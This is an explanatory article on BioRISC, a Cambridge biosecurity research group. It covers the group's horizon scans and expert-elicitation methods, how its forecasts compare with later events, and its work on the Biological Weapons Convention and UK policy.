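# BioRISC, the Biosecurity Research Initiative at St Catharine's College, Cambridge

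## What is BioRISC, and who has worked in it?

The Biosecurity Research Initiative at St Catharine's, known as BioRISC, is a small research group at St Catharine's College, University of Cambridge. The College set it up in 2019 to give policy makers evidence about biological threats, from invasive mussels to biological weapons, and about which responses work. Most of the methods the College lists for the group are ways of gathering and sorting what scientists elsewhere already know. They include horizon scans (structured searches by experts for developments that few people have noticed yet), reviews of published evidence, and fault trees (diagrams of where a protective system can fail).

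BioRISC's closest partner is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), another Cambridge group, which studies risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The two have shared people, papers and submissions to government, and some of that output can't sensibly be credited to one group alone.

Pig farmers use "biosecurity" to mean keeping disease off the farm, while arms control specialists use it to mean keeping pathogens away from people who would use them as weapons. BioRISC uses it broadly, for the protection of people, animals, plants and ecosystems from biological harm, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. This is close to the British government's usage, which *80 questions for UK biological security* (Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues, 2021), a joint BioRISC and CSER paper, adopted for its list of research priorities. The paper's examples include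 the foot-and-mouth outbreak of 2001, which led to the culling of over six million sheep, cattle and pigs and cost the UK more than £8 billion, and ash dieback, an invasive tree disease that may cost £15 billion over a century. Both count as biological security problems, although neither is mainly a danger to human health. The paper also recognises a drawback of such a broad definition, and one of its 80 questions is how different understandings of "biological security" might hinder coordinated action across government.

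### Founding and launch

In July 2018 the government published the UK Biological Security Strategy, which set out in one place for the first time what its departments were doing about biological risks. The Strategy had four pillars: understanding the risks, preventing them, detecting them early and responding to them. It also called for this work to rest on good science. But Kemp and colleagues pointed out that it did not identify the research each pillar would need. A university group that knew how to collect evidence and rank questions was clearly suited to that task.

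The organisers also used BioRISC's launch to mark the Strategy's first anniversary. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk called the initiative timely in its event notice, *BioRISC*, because governments had recently published coordinated national strategies on biological security and international discussion was growing about how to manage new biotechnologies. These included genome editing, synthetic biology (the design and construction of biological parts and organisms) and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance would. The notice was an invitation, but the timing does fit. St Catharine's College reported that the government had shown interest before the launch. When Lord Browne of Ladyton, a BioRISC member, told the House of Lords about the initiative on 15 May 2019, the minister, Lord Gardiner of Kimble, replied that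 the environment department, Defra, was "fully engaged" in it.

The David and Claudia Harding Foundation funded BioRISC. In the same year, it also made the donation behind a large programme of postgraduate scholarships. St Catharine's College reported in its *Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements* for 2023–24 that 28 of its students had benefited from the programme. At BioRISC's launch and again two years later, the College thanked the foundation for its funding but did not say how much it gave.

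The launch took place at the Houses of Parliament on 16 July 2019. St Catharine's College, in *Biosecurity*, its account of the day, describes a panel discussion in front of politicians, academics and pupils from two London schools, with Sarah Mukherjee of the Crop Protection Organisation in the chair. The panellists were:

- Austin Burt, professor of evolutionary genetics at Imperial College
- Helen Roy of the Centre for Ecology and Hydrology, who co-chaired an international assessment of invasive species
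- John Aston, chief scientific adviser at the Home Office
- Nicola Spence, the government's chief plant health officer
- Kerry McCarthy, a Labour MP and former shadow environment secretary

Most of the five worked on plants, wildlife or the environment. Months before Covid-19 appeared, none of them held a post in medicine or public health, and only Aston came from a department concerned with security.

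At the reception afterwards, Browne said he hoped BioRISC would improve collaboration between policy makers and researchers. William Sutherland, the Cambridge conservation biologist who spoke for the initiative, described its subjects and methods. He said the academics involved wanted to be useful to policy makers, and invited those present to work with them. Both men were still making the case for BioRISC in 2021. Browne wanted ministers and officials to be able to look up the evidence while they were still forming a policy, instead of waiting what might be months for it. BioRISC had by then produced over 30 peer-reviewed publications, according to St Catharine's College (2021).

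### Four areas under one roof

Sutherland set out four areas of work for BioRISC at its launch: bioengineering, invasive species, bioterrorism and emerging diseases. The College's project page lists more work in some areas than in others. On invasive species, the team extracted data from more than 200 publications that had tested ways of controlling ten major invasive plants. On emerging diseases, it carried out two large exercises in spring 2020, one on reducing the spread of Covid-19 and one on preventing further epidemics that start in animals. The team also did a horizon scan on bioengineering. On bioterrorism, Browne brokered conversations with Pool Re, the British public-private scheme that covers insured losses from terrorism, about how to insure against a biological attack.

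The College gives two reasons for combining these subjects. Defences against different biological threats may fail in the same ways, and intervention may work best at the same points, so people who deal with one threat can learn from people who deal with another. Action in one field can also affect another. The best-developed example is a 2021 review in *BioScience* by Vilà and colleagues, which the College counts among BioRISC's work. It compares invasive species with emerging infections. Environmental damage and global change encourage both, and both do most harm in communities that lack defences because they have never met anything similar. An invader can also weaken its hosts and leave them more open to disease. The review concluded that epidemiologists and invasion ecologists should work together far more closely.

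That argument is convincing for organisms that arrive by accident. A mussel on a boat hull and a virus in a traveller both arrive through ordinary movement, and border checks or early detection can help against both. The argument is less convincing for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can study the checks and look for ways round them. BioRISC and CSER seem to have made the same division when they gathered experts in Cambridge on 17 July 2019, the day after the launch, to settle the list of 80 questions. They ran the afternoon in two clusters, one on bioengineering, misuse, policy and law, and the other on invasive species, pandemics, plant disease and infections that pass from animals to people.

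The first cluster is about dual use research and tools, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Gene editing is the standard example. A scientist who alters a pathogen may learn how to treat the disease, but the alteration, or a published description of it, might also help someone make the pathogen more virulent. Specialists have not agreed on exactly what counts as dual use. Another of the 80 questions is what constitutes dual use research in the UK, how to determine it, and who decides.

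Dual use also explains the form of the field's main treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), also called the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC). The BWC bans developing, producing, stockpiling and acquiring biological and toxin weapons. It came into force in 1975, and Kemp and colleagues counted 183 member states when they wrote. Outlawing dangerous microbes would have shut down vaccine research, so the drafters made the ban depend on purpose. Article I sets out this rule, known as the general purpose criterion. It covers any biological agent or toxin, however it was made, in types and quantities that protective or other peaceful purposes cannot justify. The same anthrax culture can therefore be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a weapons programme. A virus assembled from synthetic DNA is subject to the same test as one from a sick animal, even though nobody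 could have built such a virus when the treaty was drafted. However, purposes are hard to judge from outside, and the BWC has no meaningful system of verification.

### The people

Most of BioRISC's scientists came from conservation. Sutherland held the Miriam Rothschild chair of conservation biology at Cambridge from 2006 to 2023, according to Academia Europaea, and became a fellow of St Catharine's in 2008. He promoted the systematic use of evidence in conservation decisions and used horizon scans to find environmental issues that had attracted too little attention. BioRISC largely applies the same methods to biosecurity.

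David Aldridge, a professor of zoology and a fellow of the College, studies freshwater life and the species that invade it. In 2020 he and Belinda Gallardo accepted an invitation to carry out the European Union's formal risk assessment of the invasive quagga mussel. Gorm Shackelford worked on evidence synthesis, which combines results from many studies, and developed techniques for collecting evidence faster with machine learning. Silviu Petrovan, a research associate in the zoology department, was first author of the 2020 exercise on preventing epidemics that originate in animals. Alec Christie, then a research fellow at Downing College, has written with Sutherland on how to fit evidence to particular decisions.

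Des Browne and Catherine Rhodes had the expertise in weapons and treaties. Browne, the Lord Browne of the launch, was Secretary of State for Defence from 2006 to 2008. CSER's *Lord Browne of Ladyton* also lists him as vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, and as co-founder of the European Leadership Network, a security policy group. Rhodes trained in international relations and took her doctorate as part of a project at Bradford on strengthening the BWC. She then spent seven years at Manchester, where her subjects included scientific responsibility and the international governance of genetic resources.

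Rhodes is also the clearest link between BioRISC and CSER, because she held posts in both at once. CRASSH, Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities, describes her as executive director of CSER and senior research associate at BioRISC, and she gives the same two affiliations in a University of Cambridge profile. Neither profile is dated, but CSER had an acting director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, by March 2022, so the profiles probably describe an earlier arrangement.

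The panel of six that chose the experts for the 80 questions shows the overlap in miniature. Sutherland, Aldridge and Browne belonged to BioRISC, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lalitha Sundaram to CSER, and Rhodes to both. Three researchers appear so often in the shared work that a reader could easily assume they were all BioRISC staff:

- Sundaram works on the regulation of new biotechnologies. Her CSER and university profiles give her no BioRISC post.
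- Tom Hobson led a joint submission on biological security to the Cabinet Office in March 2022, as a research associate at CSER.
- Luke Kemp was first author of both the 80 questions and the 2020 bioengineering scan. In the 80 questions paper, Kemp and colleagues list BioRISC first among their affiliations and CSER second. That order suggests he had a tie to BioRISC, but it does not settle what post he held.

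*Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry on The Biological Security Strategy* (Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues, 2022) is the most useful single record of people's affiliations, because its first footnote gives every author's position. The footnote lists Aldridge, Petrovan and Rebecca Smith, a senior research associate in zoology, as members of BioRISC, Christie as an associate, and Sutherland as "Director of the BioRISC Initiative". BioRISC therefore had a director by spring 2022, but it is unclear when Sutherland took up the title, which the College had not used for him in its launch notice or its 2021 article.

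### After 2022

The College's project page lists no activities after about 2021. In November 2022, the University of Cambridge's *Predicting and responding to future biosecurity threats to the UK* still described BioRISC in the present tense, and a CSER report from June 2023 mentioned plans for further BioRISC work.

BioRISC's formal status today is uncertain. The research sections of the College's annual reports for 2023–24 and 2024–25 do not mention it, although the later one, in St Catharine's College's *Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements* (2025), mentions Aldridge's new assessment of European freshwater bivalves and Sutherland's YouTube channel on ecology. These sections cover only highlights, so they could omit a quiet project that was still running. Neither they nor the project page records a renewal of the Harding money or an end to the initiative.

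BioRISC's director, William Sutherland, gave up the chair he held when it began in 2023 and left the College's Governing Body that September. *Prof William Sutherland CBE FRS*, his University of Cambridge profile, lists him as a research professor in the zoology department. He is also an honorary fellow of St Catharine's College. Neither his University profile nor his College profile mentions BioRISC. The collaboration behind it has outlasted the name to some extent, and Sutherland, Christie and Smith published together in *Nature* as recently as July 2026. Aldridge was still on the Governing Body in the year to June 2025.

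Sundaram has stayed closest to the original subject. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Lalitha Sundaram* lists her as an assistant research professor at both CSER and CRASSH's Centre for Pandemic Risk Management. She has also been seconded part-time to the Foreign Office's arms control and disarmament research unit. Her current projects cover pandemic exercises, biosecurity across human, animal and environmental health, and the overlap between biosecurity and artificial intelligence.

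## How do its horizon scans and other expert exercises work, and how have they held up?

BioRISC's best-documented exercise is the bioengineering horizon scan it ran jointly with CSER in 2019. The aim was to identify 20 developments that were plausible, would matter to society and were still little known. Kemp, Adam and colleagues reported the results in *eLife* as *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* and released the anonymised score sheets. The paper lists Kemp, Rhodes, Sundaram, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lauren Holt under both BioRISC and CSER, and Sutherland, who ran the workshop, under BioRISC and the zoology department.

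The group followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate"), a recent form of the Delphi technique, in which experts give anonymous judgements, hear each other's reasons and then judge again. They don't have to agree. A junior researcher can privately give a low score to a topic that a professor favours, and the organisers combine the scores arithmetically, with each expert's scores counting equally.

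### The 2020 scan, step by step

The organisers recruited 38 people, half of whom had taken part in a 2016 scan. The paper says they came from 13 countries, though it names 14. Each person submitted two to five issues, which had to be fairly narrow. "Gain of function" research, which gives organisms new or stronger abilities, was too broad, but a coming change in the rules for genetically modified crops would qualify. After merging duplicates, the organisers had 83 issues.

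Participants then had about three weeks to give every issue a single score from 0 to 1,000 for likelihood, impact and novelty combined, with no ties allowed. They also ticked a box to show whether they had heard of each issue before. The organisers considered asking for three separate scores, and for how certain people were, but decided against both because separate scores meant more work for little benefit, experts judge their own uncertainty badly, and a changed method would be harder to compare with the earlier scan. With a single score, a middling result is hard to interpret, because the scorer may have thought the issue unlikely, unimportant or not new.

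The 41 issues with the best scores went forward to a workshop in Cambridge on 9 October 2019. Beforehand, the organisers assigned each issue at least two "cynics", who read up on it. Only 25 of the 38 participants could attend, and the absentees included those from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia. The group spent about ten minutes on each issue, and the person who had proposed it had to stay silent until three others had spoken. Everyone then scored the issue again, still anonymously.

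The ranking changed a lot in the second round. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had been outside the top 20 after the first round. Kemp and colleagues took this as a sign that deliberation had been effective. People probably did change their minds, though not necessarily for the better, and some of the movement may have come from the 13 absentees, who scored only in the first round.

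The forecasting researchers Goodwin and Wright had argued that most methods miss unlikely events with very large effects, and that devil's advocates could help. So the organisers tried quietly asking two participants to propose more speculative issues, and two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. Six of the nine speculative proposals reached the shortlist and four reached the final 20. Kemp and colleagues thought this a useful addition. It may have been, but the sample is small, and nine issues drawn at random from the long list would do at least as well about one time in seven.

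The final list puts five issues within five years, nine at five to ten years and six beyond ten. The near-term group includes crops for a changing climate and state use of DNA databases, the middle group includes gene drives against farm pests, and the long-term group includes pig organs for transplant and the use of brain-altering drugs as weapons. Kemp and colleagues left the list unranked because the top 20 had similar scores, and a ranking would have suggested more precision than they had. On average, 69% of the participating specialists had already heard of each issue.

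### How private scores become a ranking

People use a scale of 0 to 1,000 in different ways. Some spread their scores across the whole range, while others put everything between 600 and 700. If the organisers simply averaged the raw scores, the people with the widest spread would have the most influence. They therefore converted each score to a z-score, which measures how far it lies from that person's own average:

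z = (score − the person's mean score) ÷ the person's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely someone's scores are spread. The organisers averaged the z-scores for each issue and ranked the issues by the result. The table shows the calculation for three people and three issues, using invented scores, with the z-scores in brackets.

| | Issue P | Issue Q | Issue R | Mean | Standard deviation |
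|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 900 (+1) | 500 (0) | 100 (−1) | 500 | 400 |
| Ben | 600 (−1) | 620 (0) | 640 (+1) | 620 | 20 |
| Carla | 700 (0) | 680 (−1) | 720 (+1) | 700 | 20 |
| Average raw score | 733 | 600 | 487 | | |
| Average z-score | 0 | −0.33 | +0.33 | | |

On raw scores, P comes first and R comes last, even though two of the three people preferred R. Using z-scores puts R first and stops Anna from deciding the result alone, but it also makes a gap of 20 points on Ben's sheet count as much as a gap of 400 on Anna's. If Ben hardly cared which issue won and Anna had good reasons for a strong view, the z-scores lose that information.

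### Why the 2017 list was so different

The earlier scan predates BioRISC. CSER organised it with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a Cambridge synthetic biology initiative, and held the workshop in November 2016. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) describes much the same procedure. The 27 participants, all based in the UK or the US, started with 70 issues, took 34 to the workshop and chose 20.

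Few of those issues reappear in the same form in the 2020 list. Both lists include replacement organs, but these are 3D-printed in the 2017 list and grown in pigs in the 2020 one. Both also cover drug manufacture outside the big companies. Kemp and colleagues attribute most of the difference to a broader definition of bioengineering, a different group of people and real changes in science and the world. In 2016, participants voted to remove brain–machine interfaces from the final list because they fell outside the narrower definition, but the 2020 list includes neuron-like probes that could give people new senses. The 2020 group also had a higher proportion of social scientists, and more of its list concerned funding and politics.

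The scoring rules probably widened the gap, because participants had to favour novelty and so would mark down any issue that had become well known since 2017.

Scorers in the 2017 paper agreed only weakly in the first round, which suggests that the choice of people matters. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between people's rankings on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), was 0.15. Wintle and colleagues called this agreement "substantial" and showed that chance was very unlikely to explain it, but statistically significant agreement can still be weak, and 0.15 is near the bottom of the scale. Only 48 of the 210 pairs of scorers had significantly correlated rankings. Averaging across many people makes the final list steadier than any one pair's views, but another panel could reasonably have chosen a rather different set of 20 issues.

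Both papers acknowledge that their lists reflect who took part. Wintle and colleagues wanted future scans to include people from other regions, particularly China. The 2020 organisers recruited more widely, but most of their participants still came from rich countries, and the paper does not name China among the countries represented. Industry and policy makers were also under-represented.

### How the scans compare with events

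The 2017 list's most famous entry is "platform technologies to address emerging disease pandemics", meaning systems that scientists can adapt to a new disease without starting again. Covid-19 arrived just over two years after the paper, and vaccine developers relied heavily on platforms they had built for other diseases. In *Prepare and plan a biosecure future*, Kemp (2021) cited this as a success for the method, with the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine as an example.

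The scan covered an important subject but got the timing badly wrong, placing platforms in its most distant group, more than ten years away. The entry discussed standard components for influenza vaccines, antibodies grown in plants, and genetic sequencing that can detect an unknown pathogen. It didn't mention messenger RNA, the basis of several of the most widely used Covid-19 vaccines. It rightly warned that such technologies would not reach everyone.

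The 2017 scan did better on human genome editing, which it placed within five years. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genomes had been edited. The 2020 paper misdates the announcement to late 2019, but its book version, *Bioengineering Horizon Scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2024), gives the correct year. The scan's timing was right, but the development was already visible, since scientists had repaired disease-causing mutations in human embryos by the time the 2017 paper came out.

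The clearest test of the 2020 list is its forecast that transplantable pig organs were more than ten years away. Surgeons at the University of Maryland transplanted a genetically modified pig heart into a patient on 7 January 2022, little more than two years after the workshop. The patient lived for two months (Kotz 2022, *University of Maryland School of Medicine Faculty Scientists and Clinicians Publish Findings*). In 2024, surgeons transplanted a pig kidney into a living person for the first time. That patient died after 52 days of heart problems unrelated to the transplant.

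In a later case that lasted much longer, Tim Andrews received a pig kidney in January 2025 and lived without dialysis for 271 days, a record when his doctors reported it, according to Mass General Brigham's *How a pig-kidney xenotransplant served as a successful bridge to human transplant*. His doctors reduced the drugs suppressing his immune system after he developed an infection, and the kidney later failed because its small blood vessels were damaged. He received a human kidney in January 2026.

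Formal trials have now begun. United Therapeutics is testing a kidney with ten gene edits, six of which add human genes. Its competitor eGenesis has permission from the US regulator for a trial in 33 patients. *This company pioneered transplants with genetically modified pig organs* (Adkison, 2026) reported in October that United Therapeutics had opened a Texas facility for commercial production, although it was still waiting for federal approval.

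The forecast of "more than ten years" was wrong by a wide margin if it referred to the first patients to receive pig organs. If it referred to pig organs as an ordinary treatment, it could still prove right, since 2030 hasn't arrived. The scans don't make clear which meaning applies. Wintle and colleagues called relevance "a subjective and fuzzy measure", and said they had in mind how soon an issue could measurably interact with risks to society. That definition is loose enough to make it easy to claim afterwards that a forecast was right.

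Neither scan gave a specific event, a date and a probability for each issue, such as a 20% chance that a living patient would receive a pig organ by 2025. A fair test would have needed these, so that anyone could count the hits and misses. When *eLife*'s reviewers asked whether the 2017 issues had come about, Kemp and colleagues replied that a comprehensive answer would need its own method and article. They picked out a few issues that had become more prominent, which is a poor test because it ignores the rest of the list. They also suggested that future scans include systematic reviews of accuracy, and planned a new scan every three years, but a third does not seem to have appeared.

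The lack of a scoring rule also limits how well the scans can be defended against critics of Delphi. Harold Sackman made the oldest complaint in 1975, that the technique presents expert opinion as systematic prediction and gives people too much confidence in it. Wintle and colleagues accepted that Delphi's record was mixed and that trend analysis would probably do better where good data exist. But they argued that no such data exist for broad questions about the future of biology, and that structured judgement works better than an ordinary meeting. Kemp and colleagues added that IDEA had outperformed prediction markets in early studies, and that a review of one long-running Delphi exercise in health had found it accurate on 14 of 18 issues.

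These are reasonable defences of asking experts in a structured way, but they are weaker evidence for these particular scans. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, used the method to estimate facts for natural resource management. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* cites the method's success in predicting which research findings other scientists could replicate. Researchers can check the answers to those questions but not a score of 700 for "suitability", so IDEA's good record elsewhere doesn't automatically apply to the scans.

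### Eighty questions

*80 questions for UK biological security* avoids much of this problem because it contains no predictions. BioRISC and CSER first planned a longer list. CSER's notice for the workshop, which carried BioRISC's name, was titled *100 Questions for UK Biosecurity*.

The organisers invited 59 experts, and 41 accepted, including people from five government bodies. Each could propose five to 25 research questions after talking to colleagues. A question had to have a factual answer that a realistic study could find, and could not depend on value judgements. The participants consulted another 168 people, and together they produced 450 questions. Thirty-two participants then voted anonymously for the best tenth of the questions in each field they knew well.

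From that point, the exercise relied much more on open discussion than the horizon scans did. At the workshop, 35 participants rewrote the questions in groups and sorted them into gold, silver and bronze, seeking consensus. They used majority votes only in the final session, when they demoted 11 of the 80 gold questions and promoted 11 others. The facilitators came from the panel that had chosen the participants, which gave the organisers more influence over the result than they had in the bioengineering scan, where the final scores were private.

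The final list has six categories:

| Category | Questions |
|---|---|
| Disease threats | 18 |
| Governance and policy | 17 |
| Invasive species | 15 |
| Securing against misuse | 13 |
| Communication and behaviour change | 11 |
| Bioengineering | 6 |

One question is how the UK could run a human quarantine effectively and get people to comply. The group settled on that question in July 2019, about eight months before the first national lockdown. Another is how well horizon scanning has worked for predicting and managing invasive species, and BioRISC could usefully have asked the same about its own scans.

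Other questions don't meet the organisers' own standard. "How do we manage 'information hazards'?" (knowledge that could help someone do harm) covers a whole field of policy and has no measurable outcome. Kemp and colleagues admitted that participants in these exercises tend to prefer general questions, and that the group had no specialists in laboratory safety or antibiotic resistance and no devil's advocates. They were still confident that a similarly diverse group would produce similar results, though nobody appears to have tested this. They welcomed a repeat after Covid-19, and CSER announced a refresh in 2023, but no new list seems to have come out.

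### Solution scans, fault trees and a database

When a problem is already obvious, listing possible responses is more useful than listing future issues. BioRISC calls this a solution scan, and it ran two on disease in spring 2020. Researchers from 13 other institutions helped with the one on Covid-19, which looked for measures that would still allow some normal life. The other covered epidemics that start in animals, and people downloaded its preprint more than 6,000 times in eight weeks.

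St Catharine's College reported that the Irish government used the Covid-19 scan to plan for the period after lockdown. The College gave no details, so it is hard to know whether the scan changed any decision. A solution scan is best used as a checklist to stop officials from overlooking an option, but a long list doesn't show which options work.

BioRISC intended its fault trees to help people choose between responses. A fault tree starts with a failure to be avoided, such as an invasive species becoming established, and works backwards through everything that would have to go wrong. This shows where one intervention could block several routes to the failure. The team planned trees for each main area of biosecurity, with experts estimating how much weight to give each route. In its example on aquatic invaders, the most effective step was to reduce the risk of species reaching the UK, followed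 by quick action once one had arrived. St Catharine's College called this finding preliminary.

The evidence database, Metadataset, uses published experiments instead of expert panels. A land manager can select the relevant studies, such as trials from one country or of a particular treatment, and the website recalculates the average result, whereas an ordinary review gives every reader the same average. BioRISC used Metadataset for its work on invasive plants. The College said that users could query the database in as little as 20 minutes, and that the team hoped to extend it to other parts of biosecurity.

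About half of BioRISC's known output was ecological. Of the ten papers and preprints the College names on its project page and in its 2021 article, four are about invasive species and a fifth describes Metadataset. The advisory work also leaned towards ecology. Aldridge led the freshwater team in a Defra-funded scan for species that might threaten British wildlife, and BioRISC answered a Defra consultation on controlling invasive species already widespread in England and Wales. The team also had the most evidence to work with in ecology. Hundreds of researchers have tested ways of killing invasive plants, but there have been very few biological attacks to study, so BioRISC had to depend much more on expert opinion about them.

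## What has it said about the Biological Weapons Convention and UK policy, and who took notice?

BioRISC and CSER have tried to reach the diplomats who negotiate over the Biological Weapons Convention and the ministers and officials who handle biological security in Britain. CSER did most of the work on the treaty. BioRISC sent evidence to Parliament in its own name, and the two groups wrote to the Cabinet Office together.

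### Why the treaty is hard to strengthen

In 1968 Britain proposed that negotiators deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which led to two treaties. The chemical treaty has an organisation with its own inspectors, who carried out 200 industrial inspections in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The BWC has no inspectors, and nobody has the power to verify the annual declarations, known as confidence-building measures, that its members can submit. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol to strengthen the BWC began in the 1990s and collapsed in 2001.

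Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands concluded that Russia had poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with the toxin epibatidine. They relied on their own analysis of samples, then presented the findings to both treaty bodies, according to the UK government's annual progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026). The BWC had no inspectorate that could have tested the samples for all its members.

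The treaty also lacks a permanent body to follow scientific developments, although its members hold a review conference roughly every five years. UN Secretary-General António Guterres pointed to both gaps in a message to diplomats on 7 December 2026, quoted in The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

Members could fix either problem, but they decide by consensus, so a single state can block a reform that everyone else supports. Even the treaty's secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, can continue only if every state agrees to renew its mandate.

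Still, the BWC may have achieved more than its design suggests. Richard Guthrie has written daily reports on its meetings since 2006. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), he argues that biological weapons never became as widespread as many commentators feared, and that the treaty played a major part in this. The treaty's effect is hard to measure, because states may have had other reasons to avoid these weapons.

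### The Cambridge workshop of April 2023

The ninth review conference took place in late 2022, during Russia's war in Ukraine, and the treaty's members could not agree on the customary review of its articles. In April 2023, 19 experts met in Cambridge to discuss what had happened and what Britain should do next. *Ninth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention* (Klein, Hobson and Sundaram, 2023) summarises the discussion. The report is CSER's alone, although Catherine Rhodes, formerly of both CSER and BioRISC, took part in the workshop.

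Klein and colleagues described two ways in which BWC meetings reach agreement without settling anything. In "consensus by deletion", delegates remove whatever they can't agree on from the final document. States may have dropped a subject because it mattered so much to them, but a reader might assume it was unimportant. In consensus by deferral, delegates leave the disputed subject to a later meeting. This leads to little action and gives the later meeting more work than it can finish, although it looks more harmless than deletion.

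The outcome of the 2022 conference did not include the article-by-article review, and members created a Working Group to deal with seven broad topics, including verification, scientific review, national laws and the treaty's finances. Klein and colleagues doubted that the group would succeed where the conference had failed.

As a workaround, they also proposed that academics and civil society organisations lead horizon scans at the margins of the BWC, or independently of it, and share the results with diplomats through informal channels. The report cited the 2020 bioengineering scan as an example of such work. Several participants thought outside experts could also help to design or carry out the treaty's own scientific review, if one were established.

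The advantage of this idea is that governments can't veto a workshop in Cambridge. They can ignore its results, though, and diplomats can't tell from a list of 20 developments what the treaty's members should do about them. The participants recognised some of the difficulties. Diplomats change posts every few years and take their knowledge with them. Delegations usually arrive at big conferences with their positions largely settled, so experts who attend only these "headline events" are probably too late. Scientists may also be reluctant to help, because universities don't necessarily reward policy work and some researchers fear that taking part would mark their own research as risky.

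### What became of the Working Group

The Working Group had 60 days of meetings over four years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*. Besides its seven topics, it had to recommend how to set up two new mechanisms, one to review science and technology and the other to help members cooperate on the peaceful uses of biology. Many developing countries regard this cooperation as a central part of the Convention's bargain.

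The group came close to a partial result in December 2024. Its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, wanted it to recommend a special conference that would formally establish both mechanisms. UNODA recorded an objection from one state, which it did not name. CBW Events' *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (2024) identified the state as Russia. The dispute was over how to interpret the 2022 conference's decisions. The chair's speech the next day suggests that Russia read them as requiring the group to finish its whole agenda before either mechanism could start.

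That speech was unusually angry. The chair told delegates that under such a delay the mechanisms would "at best" be "born old". Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, rejected Russia's reading of the text. The session closed without even a procedural report. CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024) explains that, by tradition, delegates do not name a country in open session for objecting in private talks. When Belgium asked who had objected, the meeting ended without an answer. Russia later said it had raised its nameplate to speak before the chair closed the session. Someone who read only the UN's account would not learn who had blocked the proposal, so Klein and colleagues' point about deletion applies to countries as well as subjects.

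Members could have tried to outvote the objector. Their rules permit voting, but they have never held a vote, and most states worry that they might be in the minority next time.

The group has made slow progress since then. It failed to adopt a final report in December 2025 and scheduled an extra session for February 2026, taking the days from its August meeting. At the August session, delegates worked through a draft with formally agreed text highlighted in green and text agreed in informal talks in yellow. On the first day, several of them reopened yellow passages they had already accepted. By the end of the week, 93.5% of the text was green or yellow, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

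The group was further from success than that percentage suggests. States can withdraw their agreement to any paragraph if they don't accept the whole document. The unfinished parts were among the most contentious, including economic sanctions, who could pay into a cooperation fund, and whether the new bodies should themselves work by consensus. Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier sessions, and in August the United States opposed letting donors that are not BWC members, such as the European Union, contribute to the fund. Every other delegation that spoke on the point favoured a wider pool of donors.

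Bencini warned in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding". The group's last planned session opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. The annual meeting of members on 14–16 December was due to set the dates of the next review conference, in 2027. If states leave the details of the new mechanisms unresolved until that conference, they may have to wait for the following one, in 2032, to put them into effect. Some delegates have begun to suggest quietly that a different forum might be better for strengthening controls on biological weapons. In his own reflections for CBW Events, Guthrie thought the obvious choice would be the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of these weapons.

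Klein and colleagues' scepticism has held up fairly well. The Working Group did much more than they seemed to expect, but it went almost four years without adopting either mechanism, and deferral did leave too much for its last session.

### Governance as a set of experiments

BioRISC had earlier supported an approach that did not depend on agreement between states. It helped run and fund a workshop on "novel practices" in biosecurity governance. The researcher Sam Weiss Evans led the workshop, which CSER hosted and co-funded. The workshop led to *Embrace experimentation in biosecurity governance*, which Evans and 17 co-authors published in *Science* in 2020. The co-authors included Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER, but not Sutherland, Aldridge, Browne or Rhodes.

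The workshop started from the experience of people who have to apply biosecurity rules. CSER planned for about 40 of them to meet for a day and a half. A biosafety officer in a small company may have to follow a policy written with a large university in mind. Officers also encounter projects that seem to need more or less scrutiny than the rules require. Over the previous decade, some institutions had tried new ways to decide when biological research needs security oversight and what that should involve, but they had no good system for sharing what they had learned.

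Evans and colleagues proposed treating these efforts as experiments that institutions could test and compare. At present, each institution might assume that its own system works. For example, one university might review projects only when researchers apply for funding, while another checks them again halfway through. If both recorded which concerns they caught and when, other universities could see whether the second check justified the extra work.

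The article's clearest link to the BWC is a working paper that the United States submitted to a Meeting of Experts (BWC/MSP/2020/MX.2/WP.1). St Catharine's College reported that paragraph 16 mentions the article's experimental approach. The mention shows that American officials knew of the idea and thought it worth raising with other states, but not that the United States or anyone else adopted it. BioRISC and CSER returned to the idea in their joint submission of 2022, in which they urged the UK government to follow experimental forms of governance.

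The proposal seems to have attracted little published criticism, but it would be harder to run as a real experiment than its name suggests. Deliberate misuse is so rare that a university could go decades without an incident under good or bad rules, so the experimenters would have to measure something less direct, such as how many worrying projects reviewers noticed. Publishing the failures could also show an attacker where oversight is weak. The proposal could still be useful, since institutions vary their practices anyway and could at least learn from the differences.

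### Evidence to Parliament and the Cabinet Office

BioRISC first submitted evidence to Parliament on 9 September 2019, less than two months after its launch. It made two submissions to an inquiry into biosecurity and human health by the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, one on how universities and companies could support policy and the other on international governance. St Catharine's College also reported that Browne, with help from BioRISC colleagues, had taken part in discussions about setting up a biosecurity inquiry by the same committee.

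The committee reported in December 2020 and recommended a national centre for biosecurity to bring together expertise on the full range of biological risks. The government did not accept the proposal.

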